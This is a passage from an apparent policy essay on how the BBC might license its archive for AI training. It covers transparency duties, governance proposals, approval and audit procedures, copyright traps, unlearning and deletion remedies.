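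In the Green Paper, the government considers requiring the BBC to explain how it uses AI, and giving the regulator, Ofcom, a role in enforcing this. The BBC already has AI principles that promise transparency, but DCMS reports concerns that nothing formally holds it to them. A duty to explain how the BBC uses AI would cover its trial of AI-written football updates, but probably not the sale of its recordings to a company that builds a chatbot. Yet the Green Paper also mentions a potential commercial opportunity for cultural organisations to license their datasets at scale.

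The BBC's leaders have concentrated on its bargaining position. In their evidence to Parliament in July, they asked for attribution and prominence on other companies' platforms, and for more of the rights in the programmes the BBC commissions. These changes would make a licence easier to sell but would not require the BBC to disclose its terms to licence fee payers.

In its response to the Green Paper, the MPA, which represents music publishers, asked for a stricter rule: the BBC should never license its archive for AI training without the explicit consent of the underlying copyright holders. That would protect composers, but 20 seconds of music whose copyright holders can't be traced could keep a whole programme out of a corpus unless the BBC cut the music first.

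Other critics want to change who runs the BBC. The Media Reform Coalition's *Submission to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Select Committee* (2026) proposes turning it into a mutual organisation, owned by the public, whose members would have defined powers over its decisions. Co-operatives UK's *Public consultation on the BBC* (2026) proposes a milder change, in which the BBC would remain a charter corporation but answer to a Member Council. Chivers (2026), in *A blueprint for permanent decline*, argues that more transparency and a bigger role for Ofcom have merit but would not make the BBC properly accountable.

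A council of members would struggle with the details of an AI contract, but it could settle questions of principle, such as whether the BBC should ever let a company clone its presenters' voices.

The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee recommended in October that the BBC get new public purposes on technology and on combating misinformation, either of which could justify supplying good data to AI developers. It also called for a permanent charter (Cooper-Fiske, 2026, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*). Without regular charter reviews, the public would lose an obvious occasion to reopen the BBC's AI policy, so any AI licence would need its own review date.

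New duties also cost money. The Lords committee on media told the government in September that it must fund any new responsibilities or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere (UK Parliament, *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach*, 2026). Two months later, the National Audit Office warned that further savings could weaken the BBC's data and cyber capability (Priestley, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*, 2026). Keeping provenance records depends on staff with those skills.

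### Approving and auditing a deal

The BBC could adapt an existing procedure for AI licences. Before it makes a material change to a public service, it must assess the public interest and the likely effect on the market, and Ofcom may then carry out its own competition assessment. For a large training licence, the BBC could publish a similar assessment and put the decision to its board.

The existing procedure can take more than a year, by which time a developer may have bought other data. A shorter version, with a deadline of perhaps three months and an exemption for small research projects, would be more realistic.

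When the BBC licenses its archive for AI training, it should publish the buyer's name, the material covered, the permitted uses, the length of the licence and at least a price range. Freedom of information law is a poor substitute because it does not cover information that the BBC holds for journalism, art or literature, and the BBC might argue that this includes its archive. Ofcom has also accepted the case for more openness from other broadcasters, by making ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 explain the algorithms behind their streaming services, according to IBT's *The Battle for the BBC's Future*.

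The National Audit Office could examine whether the BBC got a fair price, and Ofcom could check whether the BBC followed the procedure. Neither has an obvious right to inspect a developer's computers in California, so the licence would have to let an independent auditor check which version of the corpus went into which training run and whether the developer deleted its copies on time.

An archive can also look for leaks by adding invented sentences to the licensed copy and later testing whether other companies' models recognise them. Researchers at Imperial College London tried such "copyright traps" in 2024 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The traps worked only when they were long and appeared about a thousand times, and even then detection was far from perfect. Traps also put false text into the archive's own data, so a public archive that used them would have to keep them out of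 the preserved version and list them in the closed part of the provenance record.

### What can be undone

If the BBC discovers a serious breach, it can stop supplying files and cut off retrieval within hours. The developer can delete its copies and leave the material out of its next model. It can also filter the current model's answers, which hides some of the material's effects without removing them.

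Researchers are working on "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Proving that unlearning has worked is hard, because a model may refuse a direct question but still give the answer to a cleverly worded one. Retraining without the data is more certain but can be extremely expensive.

Regulators have occasionally gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A broadcaster's contract could require similar deletion after the worst breaches, though the makers of the largest models would probably refuse to sign.

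Developers might accept a restriction on the training method. If the BBC allowed only LoRA, the technique that worked best for the Swedish newspaper model, the developer could delete the added parameters when the licence ended and go back to the original model. This would fail if the developer had released the parameters for anyone to download, or had used the adapted model's answers to train another model, so the licence would have to forbid both.
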